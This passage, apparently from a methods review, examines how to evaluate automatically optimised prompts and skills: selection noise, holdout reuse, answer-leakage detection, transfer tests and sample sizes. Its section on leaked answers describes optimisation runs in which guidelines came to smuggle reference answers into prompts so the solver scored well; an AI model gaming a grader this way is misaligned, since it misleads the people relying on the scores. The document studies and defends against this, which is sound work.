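Lumer and colleagues then asked whether a person could have written the useful rules without any search. The version they called "hand-written" was actually the winning prompts with the answer key removed. On 100 test tasks, the original prompts scored 0.684, this version 0.731 and the full winning prompts 0.767. The rules alone recovered about 57% of the gain, but with so few tasks, the 95% interval for the rules' gain runs from −0.011 to 0.106. Removing the key lowered the score by 0.036, which is also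 too uncertain a difference to show whether the key helped.

### Selection noise in GEPA and SkillOpt

Giummarra and colleagues made a similar estimate of luck for their replication of GEPA and SkillOpt. For k candidates scored on n tasks, they approximate the apparent gain of the best worthless candidate as

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\sqrt{2\ln k},$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the change in score from task to task. This is too high when k is small. With six candidates, the second factor is 1.89 instead of 1.27, and the research agent's expected gain from luck would come out at 0.12.

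They also ran a simulation that doesn't depend on the formula. They took the changes in score on the individual selection tasks, subtracted the average so that no real improvement remained, and resampled them with random signs. They did this k times, kept the best average, and repeated the procedure 20,000 times. The table compares the simulated results with those of the four DeepSeek V4 Flash runs. Gains are in points on each run's selection score, except in the last column, which uses the paper's main measure for each benchmark.

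| Run | Selection tasks | Candidates | Typical gain from luck | Exceeded by luck in 5% of cases | Actual selection gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 100 | 9 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 1.3 | −0.6 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 100 | 20 | 5.9 | 9.1 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 50 | 20 | 6.2 | 9.8 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 100 | 3 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.6 |

GEPA's gain on MATH-500 was the only one larger than luck would normally produce, and the only one to carry over. The simulation's thresholds are approximate because it treats candidates as unrelated, although each usually builds on an earlier one.

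On HotpotQA, SkillOpt accepted an edit that actually lowered the score. The edit told the model to include qualifiers, so "8,211" became "8,211 at the 2010 census", which the scoring penalises. The selection test was too small to reliably reject such edits. With σ at 0.323, an edit that truly lowers the score by 6.2 points has about a 3% chance of looking like an improvement on 100 tasks. If a run tries 20 edits that harmful, there is about a 40% chance that at least one passes.

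With Qwen3.8-27B, the same combination raised the score on the selection set by 15.6 points but lowered the test score by 3.2. Luck on 100 tasks is very unlikely to produce a reversal that large if the scores vary about as much as DeepSeek's. The model began at 62.0% on the selection set, while the baseline scored 82.2% on the test set, so something other than the choice of questions probably differed between the two settings. The edit may have fixed a problem that existed only during selection.

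### Using one set of examples again and again

The theory of this problem is older than prompt optimisation. Suppose that someone fixes k prompts in advance and tries them all on n tasks, each of which a prompt either solves or fails. The probability that any of the measured success rates is wrong by more than ε is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

For 20 prompts, 334 tasks are enough to measure every success rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence. For 20,000 prompts, 680 tasks are enough. Testing a thousand times as many prompts therefore takes only about twice as many tasks, as long as nobody uses the scores to decide which prompts to try next.

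*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains why the guarantee fails when later candidates depend on earlier scores. The candidates are then no longer independent of the data, even if each test would have been sound on fresh data. Prompt optimisers create this dependence when they build new candidates from the ones that scored best.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine-learning competitions that shows how quickly the error can grow. In these competitions, a public leaderboard scores each submission against hidden labels. A contestant submits random guesses, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each label. With 4,000 hidden yes/no labels and 500 random submissions, the best single submission would get about 52% of the labels right, but the majority vote would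 get about 58%. On any other labels, the vote would still be right only half the time.

Their remedy, the Ladder, releases a new score only when it is clearly better than the last record. In terms of prompts, it works as follows:

1. Score the new candidate on the selection set.
2. If it beats the record by more than a margin η, round its score to the nearest multiple of η, make that the new record, and report it.
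3. Otherwise, report the old record again and keep the new score secret.

With scores between 0 and 1 and a margin of 0.1, the record can rise only about ten times, however many candidates there are. The reports therefore reveal little about the hidden examples. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) notes that the proof depends on how briefly all the reports can be described. If b bits are enough, there are at most 2^b possible histories of reports, and the simple bound can cover every candidate in all of them.

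The Ladder's error grows at most like (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), while the error of an ordinary leaderboard under attack grows like √(k/n). *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) later introduced a randomised version that improved the dependence on n from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4).

Overfitting in ordinary use is often milder than under a deliberate attack. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-quality competition and got nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. They suggest that people who use hidden examples only to check for a clear improvement are in effect already following the Ladder. SkillOpt's selection test is similar, but it has no margin and shows the reviewer the scores of rejected edits, which the Ladder would hide.

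In practice, Blum and Hardt set the margin to one standard error of the difference between the new candidate's score and the record holder's, which would be about 0.065 for the research agent. The original prompts scored 0.672, and the six candidates scored, in order, 0.725, 0.795, 0.867, 0.874, 0.805 and 0.840. The Ladder would accept only the second and third, for a selection gain of 0.195 instead of 0.202. It can keep the effects of many rounds of reuse from adding up, but a score from 24 tasks is still imprecise.

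The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues also limits what the hidden examples reveal. It compares a candidate's average score on the training examples with its average on the hidden ones. If the two are close, it returns the training score, which the user already knew. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the hidden score with some noise added. After returning a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops answering. The number of candidates it can check grows exponentially with the number of hidden examples, provided few of the candidates overfit.

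The formal guarantee requires far more data than prompt optimisers have. With 20 candidates, at most one of which overfits, the theorem's constants imply that keeping scores within 10 points with 95% confidence takes more than two million hidden examples. The constants are surely loose, but the bound isn't useful for selection sets of 24 or 100 tasks.

### Detecting leaked answers

The Ladder and the reusable holdout protect hidden examples, so they don't stop a reviewer from copying answers out of the training set. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) tried to detect copying directly. They wanted guidelines that help people write complete requests. For example, if someone asks for f′(2) without saying what f is, a good guideline would remind them to state the function.

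The guidelines were trained with two models, a prompt writer and a solver. The writer sees the incomplete question, its reference answer (usually with the reasoning or code) and the current guideline, then writes a complete prompt. The solver sees only that prompt. GEPA revises the guideline to make the solver more accurate. The reference answer stands in for what the user knows, so the writer should take the function from it but not the result. But the solver scores best if the writer puts the answer in the prompt.

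To discourage this, Richter and colleagues measure how much of the reference answer appears in the written prompt. They cut the question q, the reference answer a and the prompt ρ into all their overlapping fragments of six characters. With subscript 6 marking these sets of fragments, the leakage score is

$$\lambda=\frac{|(\rho_6\cap a_6)\setminus q_6|}{|a_6\setminus q_6|},$$

the share of the answer's fragments that the prompt repeats, not counting any that were already in the question.

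Suppose the question is "What is f′(2)?" and the reference answer is "6·2 + 2 = 14", which has seven fragments. The prompt "What is f′(2), given that 6·2 + 2 = 14?" contains all seven and scores 1. The prompt "What is f′(2)? Hint: it is 14." contains none and scores 0, although it reveals the answer just as fully.

The researchers set the limit for each dataset so that about 99% of well-written prompts would pass, which gave limits between 0.25 and 0.45. The writer gets up to eight tries. If all of them exceed the limit, the solver receives the original incomplete question. Because the score misses bare conclusions, a separate filter rejects prompts containing phrases such as "the final answer is". On medical questions, the score alone rejected 6.7% of prompts written before any optimisation, and the two filters together rejected 18.0%.

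Without these limits, the written prompts became more like the reference answers as optimisation went on. For programming problems, the guideline required the program's exact steps, down to the starting values of variables, the limits of loops and the choice between < and ≤. A solver given these details has little more to do than write out the reference program. The researchers found no guidelines with an explicit instruction to copy the answer. The search also favoured guidelines under which the writer leaked the answer by accident, because those scored well.

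The limits reduced direct copying, but the score can't detect a paraphrase, or a prompt that narrows the problem until only one answer is possible. To check further, Richter and colleagues had a model try to reconstruct the reference answer from each prompt. This was no easier than with ordinary complete questions in mathematics and medicine, but clearly easier in programming. They attribute the programming result to gaps in the original problem descriptions. For example, one reference program returns "None" for an empty string, which nobody could guess from the description. Stating such quirks makes a prompt more complete but also reveals more of the program.

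The score can also miss memorised details in the guideline, because it covers only the prompts that the writer produces. A final programming guideline, developed with the limits in place, still names three functions from training problems and describes how the reference programs work. One of its examples is a function that checks only the first word of a sentence. The guideline also instructs the writer to describe the exact algorithm in the reference answer, much as the guideline developed without limits did. Memorised details can also remain despite SkillOpt's safeguards. Giummarra and colleagues found a fact about distances in a regular octahedron and a special case for the 8-15-17 triangle in one finished mathematics skill.

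Testing on new questions can reveal memorised training answers, but not whether a guideline makes the writer leak the reference answers it sees. In the main experiments of Richter and colleagues, the writer could see the reference answers to the test questions too. With GPT-4.1-mini as the solver, accuracy rose from 1.1% to 90.6% on incomplete grade-school problems and from 33.9% to 87.6% on incomplete programming problems. The solver reached only 77.0% on the programming problems when given the benchmark's full descriptions. Some of the gain surely comes from restoring missing information, and some may come from leaks that the filters missed. The researchers call the results an upper bound because real users don't have the reference answers, and they have not yet tested the guidelines with real users.

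## Tests of whether learned guidance carries over to new tasks

Advice such as "differentiate first, substitute afterwards" might help with another derivative, a different kind of problem, or a different model. Each possibility needs its own test. The table orders the tests roughly by how much the new task differs from those the reviewer learned from.

| New task | What a gain shows | What it leaves open |
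|---|---|---|
| New items from the same source | The guidance is more than a list of training answers | The items may share topics, wording and a grader's quirks |
| New topics | The gain doesn't depend on facts about the training topics | The format and the grader are still the same |
| Problems with changed numbers or conditions | The model isn't repeating a remembered answer | Rewriting may have made the problems easier or harder |
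| Problems published after training | Neither the model nor the guidance had seen these problems | They may resemble older ones, and there are usually few of them |
| Another benchmark | The guidance suits more than one dataset | The two benchmarks may need the same skill |
| Another model | The guidance isn't tailored to one model's weaknesses | It may still fail on other problems |

### New items: counting what was fixed and broken

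Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini, on five benchmarks. The 17 edited prompts raised scores by an average of 7.9 points on the selection sets and 5.2 on the test sets. Two prompts produced more than half of the total test gain, and the other 15 gained an average of 2.5 points. GPT-5 had seen the selection items, so the selection scores partly measure how well the prompts fit those items.

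Mitra and Mahmud also counted the test items that each new prompt fixed (wrong before, right after) and broke (right before, wrong after). The last column below gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if each changed item were equally likely to be fixed or broken.

| Benchmark | Model | Items | Fixed | Broken | Net | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
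| PUPA (privacy) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 38 | 10 | 0 | +10 | 0.2% |
| IFBench (formatting rules) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 42 | 12 | 2 | +10 | 1.3% |
| MMLU (six exam subjects) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 393 | 17 | 8 | +9 | 11% |
| MMLU (six exam subjects) | GPT-4o-mini | 393 | 31 | 23 | +8 | 34% |
| Hearsay (a rule of US evidence law) | GPT-4.1 Mini | 49 | 7 | 6 | +1 | 100% |
| Hearsay (a rule of US evidence law) | GPT-4o-mini | 49 | 8 | 9 | −1 | 100% |

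On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini's prompts fixed 31 answers and broke 23, a net gain of eight. Chance could easily produce that result, although it would produce eight fixes and no breaks less than 1% of the time. The counts also matter to anyone who already relies on the old prompt, because switching would make 23 previously correct answers wrong.

Some of these changes would have happened without any edit. When Mitra and Mahmud scored an unchanged prompt twice on IFBench, one of 42 outcomes changed, compared with ten for an edited prompt. On AIME 2025, GPT-4o-mini solved four problems in one run and three in the next with the same prompt. Scoring the old prompt twice therefore estimates how many changes to expect from noise.

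The hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini shows that guidance can be entirely general and still not carry over. The prompt gives a six-step procedure for deciding whether a statement is hearsay and contains no training answers. It raised accuracy on the 25 selection items from 76% to 96%, but the model solved only one more test item than before.

Mitra and Mahmud checked for copied text by lowercasing each prompt and searching the training and test files for every eight-word sequence in it. Sixteen of the 19 prompts had no match. The other three matched only a stock mathematical phrase or the layout of true/false options. Like the leakage score of Richter and colleagues, this check misses paraphrases and very short leaks.

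A separate experiment on hearsay measured how much a real leak could affect the results. When the 64 test items were hidden from the reviewer, the number of correct answers rose from 44 to 47. When the reviewer could read them, it rose to 61.

### New topics and smaller pieces of guidance

Lumer and colleagues tested their research agent on topics that its reviewer had never seen. With the new prompts, the agent improved on 287 tasks, got worse on 147 and stayed the same on 66. Many of the largest losses came from the new instruction to begin with the answer. The agent sometimes committed to a wrong answer where the original prompts had produced a hedged report, and its reward fell from as much as 0.9 to zero. In a subset of 200 tasks, the agent gained a correct answer on 12 and lost one on 6.

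Guidance can also fail on new tasks because it describes too much of an old one. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models on office work, data analysis and tasks that involve several apps. After each task, the agent wrote skills, as text notes or programs, that it could retrieve for later tasks. One version wrote a single skill per task, while another divided the task into subtasks and wrote a skill for each.

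Skills from whole tasks lowered average success by 1.2 points when written as text and 4.1 points when written as code, compared with the same agent without skills. Skills from subtasks raised it by 1.9 and 0.5 points, respectively. This may be because two tasks seldom match from beginning to end but often share a step, such as logging in or finding a contact. The researchers also gave the subtask skills to the agent that worked on whole tasks. It did better with them than with its own skills on all three benchmarks, so the difference doesn't come only from how the agent works.

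The effects behind these averages vary widely between models. On the app tasks, subtask skills written as code raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 68.3% to 77.5%, while whole-task skills written as code lowered it from 68.1% to 52.3%.

### Changed numbers and conditions

A model that has memorised "14" for the derivative problem should fail when the numbers change. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists several ways to rewrite an olympiad problem: rephrasing it, renaming its variables, moving the same mathematics to a different setting, adding irrelevant information, or making it unsolvable.

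In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) reverse problems by hiding one number, stating the original answer and asking for the hidden number. The derivative problem might become "If f(x) = ax² + 2x − 5 and f′(2) = 14, what is a?" The answer is now 3, and a model that still answers 14 is probably repeating what it remembers. A model writes the new problem, and a model-based check confirms that the problem has a single answer and doesn't reveal it.

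Twenty models tested on original and reversed problems showed no uniform drop in scores. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 56.8% to 37.5% on AIME 2024 but rose from 69.0% to 74.2% on MATH-500. Many of the reversed AIME 2025 problems were probably easier, since Qwen2.5-7B rose from 2.1% to 25.0% on that test. Even when the average score hardly changed, models often solved different problems after the reversal than before. *RIDE* (2025) rewrote problems from two competitions to make them harder, and models lost an average of 21.73% of their original scores.

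These experiments compare models without learned guidance, so a lower score on the rewritten problems could mean that the model memorised the originals or that the rewritten ones are harder. A test of guidance can avoid this ambiguity by scoring the old and new prompts on both versions of each problem. If the new prompt adds ten points on the originals and nine on the rewritten problems, the gain doesn't depend on the numbers in the original problems. If it adds ten points on the originals and none on the rewritten problems, the guidance probably contains answers, or advice that works only for the original wording.

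### Problems published after training

Rewritten problems may still resemble text from the model's original training. Using problems from a contest held after both that training and the search for guidance avoids direct exposure to the test problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes MathArena, a platform that tests models on recent contests and on questions from new research papers. Its sources for early 2026 include 30 problems from AIME, 33 from HMMT and 103 questions from papers.

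Such contests quickly become too easy. Average performance across MathArena's benchmarks rose from 45% to 84% in a year, and guidance can barely raise the score of a model that already solves nearly every problem. The proof contests have only 6 to 12 problems each, too few to compare models reliably.

Mitra and Mahmud optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini on AIME problems from 2022 to 2024 and tested it on the 2025 contest. The score rose by 6.2 points during selection but fell from 53.3% to 50.0% on the test, where the model solved three problems it had previously missed and missed four it had previously solved. The 95% interval for the change in test score is about −21 to +14 points, so the result is consistent with either a harmful or a useful prompt.

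### Another benchmark

*Which Agent's Skill Should Change?* (2026) swaps skills between HotpotQA and LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. The study uses only the LoCoMo questions that, like those in HotpotQA, require several facts. The table shows F1 scores, which measure word overlap with the reference answer, for the study's method and an earlier one, MASkills.

| Tested on | No skills | Own method, skills from the other benchmark | Own method, skills from this benchmark | MASkills, from the other benchmark | MASkills, from this benchmark |
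|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | 50.2 | 51.5 | 53.4 | 50.2 | 46.7 |
| HotpotQA | 80.7 | 82.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 80.6 |

With the study's own method, skills learned on the other benchmark gave about 40% of the gain from native skills on LoCoMo and 60% on HotpotQA. The differences are small, and each score is an average of three runs. The MASkills columns show why the comparison needs a score without skills. On LoCoMo, MASkills' borrowed skills added nothing and its native ones lowered the score. Without that baseline, its skills would seem to transfer very well, because the borrowed ones scored higher than the native ones on both benchmarks.

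Guidance for using a tool can fail even when only the user's job changes. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), a skill for handling PDF files helped in the professional role it was developed for but lowered scores by 4.8 to 7.5 points in another.

### Chess prompts for other models

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested six ways of optimising prompts on eight models. They took 1,118 puzzles from the website Lichess and used half for optimisation and half for testing. A program can score the answers with little computation, and new games supply new puzzles. But the current puzzles are public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

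Four of the eight models improved significantly with at least one method. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most, rising 7.6 points from 26.3% to 33.9%. The researchers then took the best prompt from each of seven models and gave it unchanged to the other seven. Accuracy rose in 31 of these 49 combinations, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

A prompt's gain on one model is a poor predictor of its effect on others. The prompt optimised for Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but lowered accuracy for five of the seven others. The prompt for Jev 1.13, a much weaker player that chooses from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy for all seven other models, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%, higher than any average DeepSeek reached with prompts optimised for it.

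Lesort and colleagues chose each prompt by its best single score on the test puzzles, which exaggerates the prompt's gain on its own model. They also used the same puzzles for every model, so the results show transfer between models but not to new problems. The 49 results come from only seven prompts, so they aren't independent.

In *From Trajectories to Differentiated Skills* (2026), agents tended to benefit from skills developed with another model, though less than from skills developed with their own. Learning guidance from several models at once may make it less specific to any one of them. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* reports 73.1% accuracy with skills drawn from several models' work, compared with 36.0% to 59.4% with skills from a single model.

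### From chess puzzles to play

Lesort and colleagues tested whether better puzzle prompts also led to better play against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human. The tasks differ because a puzzle usually has one winning move, while most positions in a game don't. Three models played from ten starting positions, three times each, for up to ten moves. After each move, Stockfish calculated the regret in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn's value), which is how much worse the move was than the best one available.

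| Model | Average regret, original prompt | Average regret, puzzle prompt | Games lost by checkmate, original | Games lost by checkmate, puzzle prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 56 | 53 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4,608 | 4,517 | 9 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7,094 | 7,030 | 14 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

None of the reductions in regret is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the puzzle prompts were useless in play. Overlooking a checkmate can add up to 200,000 centipawns of regret, so a few blunders dominate the averages for the two weaker players. DeepSeek's average varied by about 740 points between runs with the original prompt, far more than the 91-point improvement. The two weaker players also lost fewer games by checkmate, though 30 games are too few to rely on.

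### Taking the guidance apart

Guidance that passes a transfer test may contain only one useful rule. Researchers can look for it by deleting one rule at a time and scoring the rest on new tasks, but this method underestimates rules that overlap. If the guidance includes both "check the arithmetic" and "recalculate the final step", deleting either may change nothing, although deleting both would lower the score. Adding each rule separately to the original prompt reveals such pairs. It also takes more tests, and with ten useless rules, at least one has a 40% chance of appearing to matter at the usual 5% threshold.

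A second control replaces the guidance with generic advice of the same length, such as "read the question carefully and check each step". If the score stays the same, the specific lessons contributed nothing. The shuffled references used with trained weights serve the same purpose. *EmbodiedEvo* (2026) runs a stricter version with a coding agent on physical tasks. The agent gets lessons from related tasks in one condition and from deliberately mismatched tasks in the other. Both conditions draw on the same 146 files, and the researchers fixed the pairings before running either, so neither the amount of text nor its overall quality can explain a difference between them.

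A third option is to have a person write the rules after seeing the same training examples as the reviewer, but not the reviewer's guidance. The "hand-written" prompt of Lumer and colleagues came from the reviewer's own text, so it can't show that anyone would have thought of the same rules without seeing that text.

### How many tasks a test needs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. The same method works for two prompts. Let σ be the standard deviation of these differences and δ the smallest real gain worth detecting. With the usual 5% threshold for significance and an 80% chance of detecting the gain, the number of tasks needed is

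$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

For Lumer and colleagues' agent, σ was about 0.32. Detecting a gain of 0.05 would therefore take 7.84 × 0.1024 / 0.0025 ≈ 320 tasks.

When answers are scored only as right or wrong, σ² equals the share of items whose score changes minus the square of the net gain. A spread (σ) of 0.32 means that about one item in ten changes. In Mitra and Mahmud's experiments, between 6% and 35% of items changed, which means many tests would need more items.

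| Real gain | Tasks needed if σ = 0.32 | Tasks needed if 25% of items change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 80 | 190 |
| 0.05 | 320 | 780 |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 4,900 |

On a 30-question contest, each question is worth 3.3 points. With σ at 0.32, a gain would have to be at least about 16 points, or five questions, to be detected reliably.

Sampling several answers to each question makes smaller differences detectable. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. The benefit is limited because more answers can't remove the random variation that comes from which questions are in the test.

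Questions on the same topic also carry less information than unrelated ones. Miller found that the true standard error on DROP, a benchmark with many questions about each passage, was three times as large as the usual formula gives. To account for this, a program resamples whole topics. It draws topics at random, allowing repeats, includes every task from each one, and recalculates the gain. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results gives the 95% confidence interval.

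Lumer and colleagues resampled individual tasks, although their 500 test tasks covered only 254 topics. If the gains on two tasks from the same topic had a correlation of 0.5, the reported interval of 0.051 to 0.107 would widen to roughly 0.045 to 0.113. Their conclusion would still hold because the wider interval excludes zero, but the interval for a smaller gain might include it.

These intervals describe one finished prompt. Evaluating the method that produced it also requires several searches, because each may find a different prompt. Treating the three searches by Lumer and colleagues as a sample of possible searches gives a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.17 around their average test gain of 0.107. Five searches with the same spread would give an interval half as wide.

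*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate standard errors by 40 to 60%. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models' scores, warns that the gap between two runs of one model can be larger than the reported gap between two models.

If a language model does the scoring, the guidance may become tailored to what that model scores highly. All the models in Lumer and colleagues' main experiment came from OpenAI, so they checked for this by rescoring 12 test tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The gain was 0.129 with this judge and 0.069 with the original judges. With only 12 tasks, the margin of error is about 0.18 either way, so neither figure is precise. A comparison with 45 human judgements was more informative. Both judges agreed with the person 80% of the time on whether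 a source supported a claim, and in most of its errors the original judge was too lenient.

### A plan for 600 problems

Suppose a team has 600 problems with reference answers, three on each of 200 topics, and expects σ to be about 0.32. It should split the set by topic, so that all three problems on a topic stay together.

| Part | Problems | What the reviewer may read | How often the team may score it |
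|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90 | Problems, attempts, scores and reference answers | Any number of times |
| Selection | 120 | Only whether a candidate was accepted | Once per candidate, with at most ten candidates per search |
| Test | 390 | Nothing | One batch at the end |

The test set is larger than the 320 problems calculated above because topics overlap. If gains within a topic have a correlation of 0.1, the test needs a fifth more problems, or about 385. If answers are scored right or wrong and a quarter of the scores change, 390 problems would be enough to detect only gains of about eight points or more.

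On 120 selection problems, the best of ten worthless candidates would appear to gain about 0.045, compared with 0.10 on 24 problems. The team can reduce this false gain further by accepting a candidate only if it beats the current record by 0.03, about one standard error. The Ladder and the reusable holdout follow the same principle of limiting how much a selection set reveals.

The team runs five separate searches and freezes the winner of each. Before looking at any test result, it also prepares a hand-written prompt and a piece of generic advice as long as the longest winner. It then scores the five winners and these two controls once each, and the original prompt twice to measure noise. That makes nine passes over the test set, or 3,510 attempts. If anyone revises the guidance after seeing the results, the test set has become a selection set and the next test needs new problems.

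The team also writes a version of each training problem with different numbers, then scores the original and winning prompts on both versions. With 90 pairs of problems, this test can detect a difference in gain between the versions only if it is large, about 0.13 or more. A prompt that mostly stores answers should produce a difference that large if the model can't otherwise solve the problems.

The team should decide in advance how it will interpret the results:

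| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The winners' average gain on the test is clearly above zero, and they also clearly beat the generic advice | The learned guidance transfers to new topics from this source |
| The winners beat the original prompt but not the generic advice | There is no good evidence that the specific lessons helped |
| The winners gain in selection but not on the test | The selection gain was luck or was specific to those problems |
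| The winners gain on the original training problems but not on the rewritten ones or the test | The guidance probably stores answers |
| The winners do no better than the hand-written prompt | The guidance may transfer, but there is no evidence that the search was worth its cost |

"Clearly" means that the 95% interval excludes zero after resampling both topics and searches. With only five searches, the team should also report the gain from each one and the items that each winner fixed and broke. If a language model does the scoring, the gain should persist with a judge from another model family.

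A result near zero also needs careful interpretation, because the interval for a single prompt on this test would extend about 0.035 on either side of the measured gain. A measured gain of 0.01 would therefore rule out a real gain of 0.05, but one of 0.03 would not.

The team can test transfer to another model by running the frozen prompts on the same 390 problems and comparing the results with that model's score under the original prompt. The team needs problems from outside the 600 to claim transfer to another benchmark or to later contests.
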